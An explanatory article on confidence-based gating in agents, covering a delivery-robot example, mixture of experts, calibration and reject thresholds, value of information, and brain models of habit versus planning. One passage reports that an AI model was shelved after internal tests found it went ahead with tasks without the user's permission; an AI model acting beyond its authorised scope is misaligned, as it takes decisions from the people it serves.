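# Using Confidence to Decide Which Part of an Agent Should Act

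## What it means to let confidence decide which subsystem acts

Many agents contain more than one *subsystem*, a part that can propose or carry out actions by itself. An animal can follow a habit or plan a route, and a software assistant can answer a question itself or pass it to a person. In one common design, a separate component, the *gate*, selects which subsystem acts at a given moment. The gate may follow fixed rules, such as "use the planner indoors". It may also use *confidence*, an estimate of the probability that a subsystem will succeed, made by that subsystem or by something else. Neuroscientists have modelled the brain's choice between habit and planning in roughly this way.

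Confidence is an estimate of *reliability*, which is how often a subsystem succeeds in a given kind of situation. Most of the difficulties with confidence gating arise because this estimate can be wrong, and the gate has access only to the estimate when it chooses a subsystem.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels along city pavements. Its habit controller, trained on past trips, turns camera images directly into steering commands within milliseconds. Its planner maps the surroundings, tests routes in simulation and takes about two seconds to produce one. A remote operator can look through the robot's cameras and drive it herself, but she looks after thirty robots, and every call takes time.

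For each stretch of pavement, about twenty metres, the gate goes through the same steps:

1. The habit controller proposes a steering command, together with its confidence that the robot will reach the end of the stretch without a collision or a stall.
2. The gate compares this number with a *threshold*, the confidence above which a subsystem may act. Suppose the threshold is 90%. If the number is higher, the robot drives on.
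3. If it is lower, the robot slows down while the planner computes a route and a confidence of its own, and the gate makes the same comparison.
4. If the planner falls short as well, the *fallback* takes effect, meaning whatever happens when the gate clears no subsystem. Here the robot stops at the kerb and calls the operator.
5. The robot logs how the stretch went.

On a familiar street, the habit controller's confidence is 97%, so it drives. At some roadworks, its confidence drops to 60% while the planner's is 93%, so the planner drives. In a courtyard where a new fence blocks the path, neither's confidence exceeds 70%, so the robot stops and calls for help. This gate checks the habit controller first because it is quick. Another design would run both and choose between them when both clear the threshold, which is called *arbitration*.

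The confidence numbers mean little until someone defines what counts as success and over what distance. If the habit controller succeeds on 97% of stretches, and the stretches are independent, it completes a fifty-stretch trip without a failure only about 22% of the time.

Suppose heavy rain blurs the camera. The habit controller's reliability falls to 70%, but its confidence stays at 97% because nothing in its training connected blur with failure, so the gate lets it drive. The first four steps would not reveal the problem, and it would appear in the log only after some collisions.

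### Where the design comes from

Roboticists were building similar gates around 1990. In their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe the structure as "gated behaviors", in which each behaviour maps the state of the environment to low-level actions and a gating function picks the behaviour whose actions the robot executes. A designer could fix either the behaviours or the gating function by hand and have the robot learn the other. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, Maes and Brooks (1990) fixed the behaviours and used positive and negative feedback to learn when each should be active. Their six-legged robot learned to coordinate its legs and walk forward. Mahadevan and Connell fixed the gating function and had the robot learn the behaviours.

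The learned gate soon had a neural-network version, the mixture of experts. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small networks, the experts, alongside a gating network that typically received the same input. The gating network computes a score $x_j$ for each expert and converts the scores into weights:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(x_j)}{\sum_i \exp(x_i)}$$

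The weights $p_i$ are positive and sum to one, and the system uses them as probabilities to pick at random the expert that produces the output. In the simplest version, training minimises the expected squared error $\sum_i p_i \lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$, where $d$ is the correct output and $o_i$ is the output of expert $i$. Training raises an expert's weight for a case if its error is smaller than the weighted average over all experts, and lowers it if the error is larger. Scoring the experts separately led them to specialise, whereas earlier systems blended their outputs, so each expert had to compensate for the others' errors and many experts worked on every case.

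Jacobs and colleagues tried this on four vowels recorded from 75 speakers. A mixture of four experts needed 1,124 passes through the training data on average, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network of similar size, and both then classified 90% of the test cases correctly. On a harder task with ten vowels, the mixture was also more accurate. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, measured 15.1% errors on new speakers, compared with 23.3% for a single network with the same input. They also found that by the end of training the gate nearly always put a weight close to 1 on a single expert.

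Weights that must sum to one only compare experts with each other, so a weight close to 1 does not imply high confidence. If two experts are both very poor on some input and one is slightly less so, the gate can still give that one a weight of 0.99. The 1991 gate cannot reject every expert, so it has no fallback. In the delivery robot's fenced-off courtyard, it would give control to one of the two controllers, however poor both were. To decide that no subsystem should act, a gate needs an absolute estimate for each one.

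*Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) came closer to this. Its simulated agent has a sensorimotor layer for fine adjustments and a cognitive layer for choosing strategies, and each layer assesses its own control. The sensorimotor layer does this by comparing the predicted effects of an action with what the agent then senses. For example, an inline skater compensates for rough ground without changing technique, and changes how she moves only when she can no longer keep stable control. The tests, which the paper describes as first evaluations, used one simulated scenario, so they support the idea of self-assessed control but don't show how well it would work for a robot on a street.

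### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose the planner assigns 70% confidence to getting through each of two stretches. One crosses a busy cycle path, where cyclists occasionally and unpredictably block the way. The other ends at a door that may be locked, and the planner has no record of whether it is. A gate with a 90% threshold treats both stretches the same way. The operator can look up whether the door is locked, which will move the 70% close to 0 or 100%, but she knows no more than the robot does about when a cyclist will block the way.

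*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be at fifty-fifty on both, but more information, such as a dictionary entry, can resolve only the uncertainty about the word. They grant that the distinction may be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide immediately. It matters when the agent can refuse, delay, or gather more information, all of which a gate with a fallback can do.

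Asking, then, reduces only the epistemic part. (Handing over the controls is another matter. The operator may simply be better than the planner at crossing cycle paths, in which case a call pays off there too, but through her skill rather than through anything she tells the robot.)

Even epistemic uncertainty can be reduced only by information from the right source. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. Somebody has tossed a coin and hidden the result. All the training data come from region A, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. In region B, the label is the result of the toss. An agent about to enter region B lacks exactly one bit of information, which it can get from a single observation in region B but not from a million more in region A. Likewise, another year of trips through the old district will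 teach the delivery robot nothing about the doors of a new hospital, and an operator who knows only the old district cannot help either. Young also shows that disagreement among separately trained networks, a popular stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the uncertainty itself stays the same.

Some researchers doubt that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated at all. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that the definitions in use contradict one another. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models remaining. The boundary also moves once an agent can ask follow-up questions. A system that can only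 answer has to treat the ambiguity in a request as irreducible noise, but if it can ask what the user meant, the ambiguity becomes a gap in its knowledge. They also cite measurements by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two uncertainties tended to rise and fall together across a wide range of methods, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

That last result is a problem for a gate that takes two separate numbers as input and relies on the split between them. It matters less if we use the distinction only to think about the robot, because the practical question there is whether any query the robot can make would move its confidence across the threshold, and how much time or effort that query would take.

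### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, so that 80% of the stretches given 80% confidence go well. *Discrimination* is the degree to which successes receive higher confidence than failures. A gate needs both, and estimates can have either without the other.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines as follows. Sort the cases into bins by confidence. In each bin $b$, take the gap between the average confidence, $conf(b)$, and the share of successes, $acc(b)$. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases $n_b$ out of the total $N$:

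$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert acc(b) - conf(b) \rvert$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. An AUROC of 1 means that every success has higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A third measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

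An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and reports 35% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because successes and failures get the same confidence. The gate therefore can't separate them at any threshold. A threshold above 35% blocks every task, including those that would have succeeded, while one below 35% lets every task through, including the 65% that fail.

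Suppose the tasks are a hundred deliveries. Fifty go to streets where the robot's map is current, and 35 of those succeed. The other fifty go to streets where the map is out of date, and all of them fail. Three ways of assigning confidence then compare like this:

| Confidence (current map / outdated map) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Gate at 60% | Gate at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
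| 35% / 35% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | clears none | clears none |
| 70% / 0% | 0 | 0.88 | 0.11 | clears 50, of which 35 succeed | clears none |
| 95% / 40% | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.22 | clears 50, of which 35 succeed | clears 50, of which 35 succeed |

The third estimator ranks the deliveries exactly as the second does but overstates every probability. This does no harm at a threshold of 60%, but at 80% the gate clears fifty deliveries that the estimator rates at least 80% likely to succeed, and fifteen of them fail. AI agents that estimate their own chances of success mostly overestimate them too. The first and third estimators have opposite defects but nearly the same Brier score, so a designer could not tell from that score alone what to repair.

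The third is much easier to repair. With a log of past outcomes, the designer can replace every 95% with 70% and every 40% with zero, and the correction will hold as long as new deliveries resemble the logged ones. Relabelling a constant 35% cannot separate good deliveries from bad. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates confidence signals by AUROC because a model's self-reported figures are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative. AUROC is a sensible way to compare signals, but it is not enough for a gate, whose threshold is a number on that scale.

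Calibration gets less attention than it should. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of prediction models came with a measure of discrimination but only 36% with a measure of calibration. A designer also cannot assume that a method with one property has the other. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared confidence estimators for language models and found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

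All these measures are computed from logged cases whose outcomes are already known. On a log from a dry summer, the robot's habit controller could have an ECE near zero and an AUROC near 1, but the camera would still blur in the first heavy rain. Anyone who builds such a gate must therefore work out what would justify a confidence figure before the outcome is known, and whether the gate still works when its subsystems err, compete for control, or meet something new.

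## Setting the threshold for acting

The delivery robot's 90% threshold has so far had no justification. A designer can derive one from three values: the gain $B$ if the subsystem succeeds, the loss $L$ if it fails, and the value $F$ of the fallback. All three must be in the same unit, such as money, and $L$ is a positive number. If the subsystem succeeds with probability $p$, the expected value of letting it act, meaning the average result over many such cases, is

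$$pB - (1-p)L$$

The gate should clear the subsystem only if this exceeds $F$. Adding $L$ to both sides and dividing by $B + L$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{F + L}{B + L}$$

Suppose finishing a stretch of pavement is worth 10, a collision or stall is worth −90, and stopping at the kerb is worth 0. The threshold is then 90/100, or 0.90. If stopping means calling the operator, and the call lowers the value of stopping by 5, then $F = -5$ and the threshold falls to 85/100, or 0.85, so the robot should accept more risk when its fallback is worse.

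That calculation subtracts 5 for the call but adds nothing for what the operator then achieves. If she drives the stretch herself and succeeds 99% of the time, the call is worth 9.9 − 0.9 − 5 = 4, and the threshold rises to 0.94. So $F$ has to include the value of what the fallback achieves as well as the penalty for using it. The same applies to a gate that checks its subsystems in turn. The alternative to the habit controller is the planner, and the robot stops only if the planner falls short too. If passing control to the planner is worth 5 on average, the habit controller's threshold should be 0.95. At 92% confidence, the habit controller's expected value is 2, which is better than stopping but worse than trying the planner.

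### Chow's rule and its relatives

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an input. In the usual statement of his rule, a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$. That corresponds to $B = 0$, $L = 1$ and $F = -c$, so the threshold is $1 - c$. With $c = 0.2$, for example, the system should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 0.8. Any other set of values can be rescaled to this form by setting

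$$c = \frac{B - F}{B + L}$$

This is the value lost by stopping instead of succeeding, divided by the difference in value between success and failure. For the robot with $F = 0$, it is 0.1.

The number $c$ is also the highest probability of error at which the gate should accept a case. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the same ratio, the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error, as the target error rate for all the answers a language model gives. This target is too loose if each case has its own error estimate. Under Chow's rule, most accepted cases have an error probability below $c$, so their average error rate is also below $c$. The average can reach $c$ only if the gate accepts some cases that it should reject.

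Doctors have used a similar rule since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, which gives the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating her have equal expected value. It uses four values, because leaving a sick patient untreated is worse than leaving a healthy one untreated. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used the same four-way comparison for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated whether he wanted to schedule a meeting. If holding back is worth $F_1$ when acting would have succeeded and $F_0$ when it would have failed, the threshold becomes

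$$p > \frac{F_0 + L}{(F_0 + L) + (B - F_1)}$$

When $F_0$ and $F_1$ are equal, this is the robot's formula again.

Any scoring scheme that allows abstention sets a confidence threshold for answering, even if nobody chose it deliberately. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common reward scheme for training language models, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, sets the threshold at 0.5. To get a threshold of 0.85, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 0.15 for a correct answer and deducts 0.85 for a wrong one. The expected score for answering is then $p - 0.85$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct.

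### The most confident subsystem is not always the best

Suppose a parked van blocks the pavement. The robot has a cautious skill, which takes a detour around the block, and a risky one, which goes onto the road to squeeze past the van. The detour makes the parcel late, so success is worth less, but if the detour fails, the robot usually just gets stuck.

| Skill | Confidence | Gain | Loss | Expected value |
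| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detour | 98% | 3 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Squeeze past, quiet road | 95% | 10 | 90 | 5.0 |
| Squeeze past, fast road | 99% | 10 | 1,000 | −0.1 |

On the quiet road, a gate that always picks the most confident skill takes the detour and gives up 2.3 on average. On the fast road, the same gate sends the robot into traffic because that skill has 99% confidence and the detour has 98%. The detour would be better there, and even stopping would be slightly better. Confidence alone is enough to choose between skills only if their gains and losses are the same. Otherwise the gate should compare expected values.

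A cautious skill can also be a smaller version of the same task. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends "doing less" in this way under uncertainty, because it still helps the user without leaving them a bad guess to undo.

### Delay and the value of information

The gate should also subtract the loss caused by waiting from the value of any option that takes time. The planner's two seconds hardly matter on an empty pavement, but the operator's delay can matter a great deal. Suppose each minute at the kerb subtracts 1 from the value of calling her, the call itself subtracts 5, and she is busy with other robots for the next fifteen minutes. If the call again has no benefit to offset these losses, $F$ is −20 and the threshold drops to 0.70.

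That is the correct answer for one robot, but it is awkward for a fleet. The robots take their biggest risks when the operator is least available, and if a company cuts operators, every robot takes more risks. A minimum threshold would prevent this but make waits longer.

Some delays give the robot useful information. For the door that may be locked, the planner's confidence is 70%. If getting through gains 10 and getting stuck loses the usual 90, trying the door has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90 = −20, so the robot should stop and get 0. If it can first look up whether the door is locked, it will go through in the 70% of cases where the door is open and stop in the rest, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot should therefore look first if doing so loses less than 7. The *value of information* is this difference between the best expected result with the information and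 the best without it.

The lookup's value depends on how close the robot's confidence is to the threshold. At exactly 90%, the lookup is worth 9, the maximum. At 97%, the robot would go ahead anyway, so the lookup is worth only 2.7, the expected loss it prevents. If the lookup costs 1, the robot should stop without looking when its confidence is below 10%, go ahead without looking when it is above about 99%, and look in between. Having a reliable lookup at that cost therefore raises the confidence needed to go ahead without looking from 90% to about 99%.

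Horvitz derived two thresholds of this kind for LookOut, which could do nothing, ask the user, or act. In medicine, *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* credits a 1980 model by Pauker and a colleague with two similar thresholds. Under the model, a doctor neither tests nor treats below the test threshold, and treats without testing above the treatment threshold.

Information that cannot change a decision has no value for it. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies this to medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to affect what the doctor does. If a closer look at the door would move the robot's confidence from 70% to either 80% or 55%, the robot should not spend time looking, because it would stop in both cases.

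Planning can count as gathering information, since the planner spends time finding out which action is better. *Value-of-Information based Arbitration between Model-based and Model-free Control* applies this idea in a gate that uses uncertainty to estimate whether planning is worth the time. The agent outperformed two versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning habits, one with replay of past experience and one without. Neither version plans, so the comparison does not show that the value of information is a better basis than plain confidence for choosing between planning and habit.

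### What an error in the confidence costs

Suppose the habit controller reports 92% confidence in situations where it succeeds 75% of the time. With a threshold of 0.90, the gate lets it drive. The gate calculates an expected value of 9.2 − 7.2 = 2, but the true expected value is 7.5 − 22.5 = −15. Stopping is worth 0, so driving loses 15 on average for each such stretch. If stopping means making a call with a value of −5, driving is worse than calling by 10 on average.

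In general, when an error puts the confidence on the wrong side of the threshold $t$, the expected loss is

$$(B + L)\,\lvert p_{\text{true}} - t \rvert$$

The opposite error, reporting 75% when the truth is 92%, loses only 2, because 92% is close to the threshold. If the reported and true probabilities are on the same side of the threshold, the error doesn't change the choice between acting and stopping, so it causes no loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to build classifiers that learn when to reject without estimating exact probabilities. When stakes are high, however, an error of 2.5 percentage points can do more damage than a 17-point error did at the lower threshold. If a failure loses 990, the threshold is 0.99, and a controller that reports 99.5% but succeeds 97% of the time loses 20 per stretch.

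*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are misestimated, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. The equivalent in a robot would be a separate threshold for each subsystem, set at the stated confidence at which that subsystem is right 90% of the time.

Experiments with language models show how much these errors matter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. A model should then answer only if its confidence exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or about 0.91 for a penalty of 10. The models went on answering almost everything as the penalty rose to 100. When the researchers themselves applied the threshold to each model's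 stated confidence, all ten models scored better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below zero, less than they would have earned by never answering, because their stated confidence was far too high for even the correct threshold to work well.

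Some models respond to a stated confidence threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four did worse than if they had always abstained. Moon's own tests covered twelve versions of small open models. Telling them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model is following the threshold.

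Having the gate apply the threshold is therefore safer than leaving it to the subsystem. An external threshold guarantees that a stricter setting never lets more answers through, though the resulting decisions can still be poor. When Moon corrected the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and used the correction on another, the external threshold did worse at 0.75 than the simple instruction to answer or abstain.

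### Objections to the rule

One objection is that designers rarely know the costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead limits how often the system may reject. For the robot, the limit could be the number of calls the operator can take. But a limit on calls still produces a threshold, and any threshold implies something about costs. If stopping is worth 0, a threshold of 0.90 treats a failure as nine times as bad as a success is good. It is better to state that ratio so that people can dispute it, including the pedestrians who would bear some of the loss.

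The designer also needs only a rough ratio. If everyone agrees that a failure is between five and twenty times as bad as a success is good, the threshold lies between 0.83 and 0.95. Any remaining disagreement affects only the stretches whose confidence falls in that range, and the gate could send those to the operator.

A second objection is that one threshold cannot serve situations with different stakes. This is correct, because the formula gives a higher threshold when failure costs more. The robot's threshold should be 0.80 on an empty path, where a failure costs 40, and 0.98 outside a school, where it costs 490. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives a similar example from medicine, where doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*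 (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost $c(x)$ that depends on the case $x$, which makes the threshold $1 - c(x)$.

OpenAI's advice on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026, roughly follows the same idea. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to keep working on reasonable, reversible assumptions but to check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions. A variable threshold adds a new way to fail, because a gate that misclassifies the school as an empty path will use the 0.80 threshold around children. The formula also covers only one decision at a time, but a small risk of irreversible harm adds up when an agent takes it repeatedly.

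The third objection is that confidence of success is not permission. Suppose the planner is 99% confident that the robot can cut across a private garden. At the usual stakes the expected value is 9, so the gate clears it. Raising $L$ misses the problem, because $L$ counts only when the crossing fails, and a robot that crosses without a scratch has still trespassed. A designer could instead set $B$ below $F$ for every forbidden action, so that no level of confidence would be enough. But that requires knowing which actions are forbidden, and a gate that has this knowledge can simply check it before it looks at the confidence. (Whether an agent gains anything by letting a person overrule it is a separate problem, which the off-switch game models.)

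In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had problems with "scope authorization" and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Better estimates of its chance of success would not have shown whether it was allowed to proceed.

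## Estimating reliability from a track record

The threshold formula takes a probability of success as its input. So far the delivery robot's controllers have reported that number themselves, but a gate can instead estimate it from the accuracy of their past predictions. The planner predicts where a turn will take the robot, and the habit controller predicts how well a steering command will turn out. The gate can compare each prediction with what happens next and keep a running score of the errors. The best-studied gates of this kind are models of how brains choose between habit and planning.

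### Why a rat keeps pressing the lever

To find out whether a rat acts from habit, researchers first train it, while hungry, to press a lever and then fetch a food pellet from a tray. They then devalue the pellets, either by feeding the rat until it is full or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, they let the rat press the lever but deliver no food, so it cannot learn anything new about pressing. A rat that plans ahead should press less, because it no longer wants what the lever delivers. Rats do press less after moderate training, but after long training they keep pressing.

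*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this as competition between a planner and a habit system, decided by their uncertainty. The planner, or "model-based" system, learns which action leads where and searches ahead to calculate each action's value. The habit system, or "model-free" system, stores a single value for each action in each situation, with no record of what the reward was. Each system holds a probability distribution over an action's value, with the mean as its estimate and the variance as its uncertainty. For each action, the gate uses the estimate with the smaller variance, even if the other estimate is higher. The animal then chooses an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen.

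The variance covers only epistemic uncertainty, so it is zero if a system knows that a lever pays off exactly half the time.

The planner is more certain early in training because it uses data more efficiently. One new observation immediately changes its estimates for every earlier step, while in the habit system, information about the reward moves back one step at a time. But the planner's search is laborious and error-prone, and the model adds some noise for every step searched, whereas the habit system only looks up a stored number. After long training, the habit system is therefore more certain about the lever press, which is two steps from the food.

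Suppose both systems then value the press at 0.8, with a variance of 0.01 for the habit system and 0.02 for the planner. When the food loses its appeal, the planner's estimate drops to 0.1, but the habit system's stays at 0.8 because its stored number contains no information about the pellets. If the variances stay the same, the gate keeps using the habit system's estimate, and the rat presses for food it does not want. The delivery robot made the same mistake in heavy rain, when its habit controller had an excellent record that did not cover what had changed.

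The model also accounts for two exceptions. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. In the model, this happens because spreading their experience over more actions hurts the habit system more. Going to the tray also remains sensitive, since it is only one step from the food and needs little search. The evidence for the second exception is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues used, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled the normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

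Other lesions support two separate systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region linked to habit, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. With damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats keep pressing the lever after devaluation. The evidence that uncertainty decides which system acts is weaker, because the simulations reproduce only the qualitative pattern, and the habit system's advantage late in training depends on the noise assumed in each step of search.

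### A cheaper score

Keeping full probability distributions takes a lot of computation, and if the gate needed as much computation as planning, habits would no longer save any. *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) replaced the distributions with running records of prediction errors.

The habit system's error is the difference between what it predicted and what it got. It predicted the value $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. It got a reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$, in which its next action $a'$ has a value of its own:

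$$\delta = r + Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The gate tracks the typical size of this error, $\Omega$, and updates it after every step at a rate $\eta$:

$$\Omega \leftarrow \Omega + \eta\,(|\delta| - \Omega)$$

The habit system is more reliable when $\Omega$ is lower. The planner's error is $1 - T(s,a,s')$, where $T$ is the probability it had given to the situation that followed. If the planner gave a probability of 0.9 to ending up in the red room, its error is 0.1 if the agent arrives there and at least 0.9 if the agent arrives anywhere else. The model counts errors below a cutoff as zero and uses Bayesian inference to estimate the planner's reliability from its history of errors.

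Let $x_H$ and $x_P$ be the reliabilities of the habit system and the planner, and let $w$ be the weight on the planner. Control flows towards the planner at a rate $\alpha$, which is high when the habit system is unreliable, and back at a rate $\beta$, which is high when the planner is unreliable:

$$\alpha = \frac{A}{1+e^{Bx_H}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{A'}{1+e^{B'x_P}}, \qquad \Delta w = \alpha(1-w) - \beta w$$

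The constants $A$, $A'$, $B$ and $B'$ differ from person to person, and researchers fit them to each person's choices. The value that guides behaviour is a blend, $wQ_P + (1-w)Q_H$, whereas the gate in the 2005 model assigns each decision to one system.

The participants played a game in which two button presses in a row led to a coloured coin. In some blocks, only coins of one colour paid out, and that colour changed from trial to trial, which favours planning. In others, every coin paid out. The researchers also varied how predictable the buttons were. A press led to its usual destination 90% of the time in some blocks and only 50% in others, where planning is nearly useless.

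The table below applies the rules to six trials. To simplify the arithmetic, it scales the habit system's errors from 0 to 1, sets $x_H = 1 - \Omega$, and replaces the Bayesian step with a running share of correct predictions. The update rate is 0.3, both $A$s are 2 and both $B$s are 3. In trials 1 to 3, the paying colour keeps changing, so the habit system's predictions are far off. From trial 4, every coin pays, but the buttons have become unpredictable.

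| Trial | Habit error | Planner's prediction | $x_H$ | $x_P$ | Weight on planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | correct | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.8 | correct | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.8 | correct | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

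The planner fails on trial 4 and the habit system does well, but the planner still has most of the weight until it fails a second time.

### Evidence from scanners and lesions

Lee and colleagues scanned people's brains while they played this game, used the fitted model to compute both reliabilities on every trial, and looked for regions whose activity tracked them. They found two at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex. As the planner's weight rose, the coupling between these regions and the areas that store habit values weakened. The gate may therefore work mainly by holding habits back.

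Brain scans show only correlations, but brain stimulation provides some causal evidence. In *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, researchers passed weak currents through the scalp over the left prefrontal region that tracks the reliabilities. Excitatory and inhibitory stimulation shifted control between habit and planning in opposite directions. The region may also have a more general role, since *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* reports overlapping activity when people weigh others' advice against their own experience.

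Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, tested whether the difficulty of planning matters as well as its reliability. Their 24 participants played a similar game in which the second step offered either two or four options. People planned more when there were more options, although the researchers had expected them to fall back on habit. They returned to habit only when the buttons were unpredictable as well. The best-fitting of 117 versions of the model multiplied $\alpha$ by a factor twice as large for the harder task. If the two rates are equal to begin with, doubling $\alpha$ raises the planner's long-run weight from 1/2 to 2/3.

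That may be less surprising than it looks, because with four options instead of two, the habit system tries each one less often and learns its value more slowly, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In the 2005 model, the same explanation applies to the rats that learned two actions for two foods. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish a preference for planning in hard tasks from a sensible response to a poorly trained habit.

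Some arbitration involves no planning. Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, studied monkeys that chose between two pictures, one on each side of a screen. In some blocks of trials one picture was rewarded more often, and in others one side was. The monkeys had no signal for which kind of block they were in, and the better and worse options swapped at some point in each block. So they needed one system that learned about pictures, another that learned about sides, and some way to decide which to trust.

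Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning the value of objects, chose the better option about 21 percentage points less often than healthy monkeys in picture blocks, but did not differ reliably from them in side blocks. Monkeys with damage to the amygdala did worse than healthy monkeys in both, by about 10 points in picture blocks and 7 in side blocks. Since there is no clear evidence that the amygdala contributes much to learning about sides, Woo and colleagues suspected that the damage had affected the gate. They conclude from their models that the amygdala sets the initial balance between the two systems and helps shift it towards the one that fits the block. The groups contained only three to six animals, and the conclusion about the gate rests on fitted models, but a faulty gate would explain why these monkeys did worse in side blocks even though their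 system for learning about sides seemed intact.

### Better than the rest, or good enough

Like the mixture of experts, these models use a relative test, which only compares subsystems with each other and so always leaves at least one in control. If both reliabilities in the coin game fall to 0.1, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $w$ settles at 0.5, and the player acts on the average of two unreliable estimates.

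Koechlin (2014), in *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making*, proposes an absolute test. The brain estimates the probability $\lambda$ that the strategy now in control fits the current situation, and keeps it only while it is more likely to fit than not ($\lambda > 1 - \lambda$). Otherwise, it builds a new strategy from a mixture of old ones.

To estimate $\lambda$, the brain has to compare the strategy with every alternative, including ones it has never met. That is impossible to do exactly, so the theory uses a stand-in that treats all outcomes as equally likely. If $p$ is the probability that the strategy gave to what actually happened, and $g$ is the stand-in's probability, Bayes' rule gives

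$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda p}{\lambda p + (1-\lambda)g}$$

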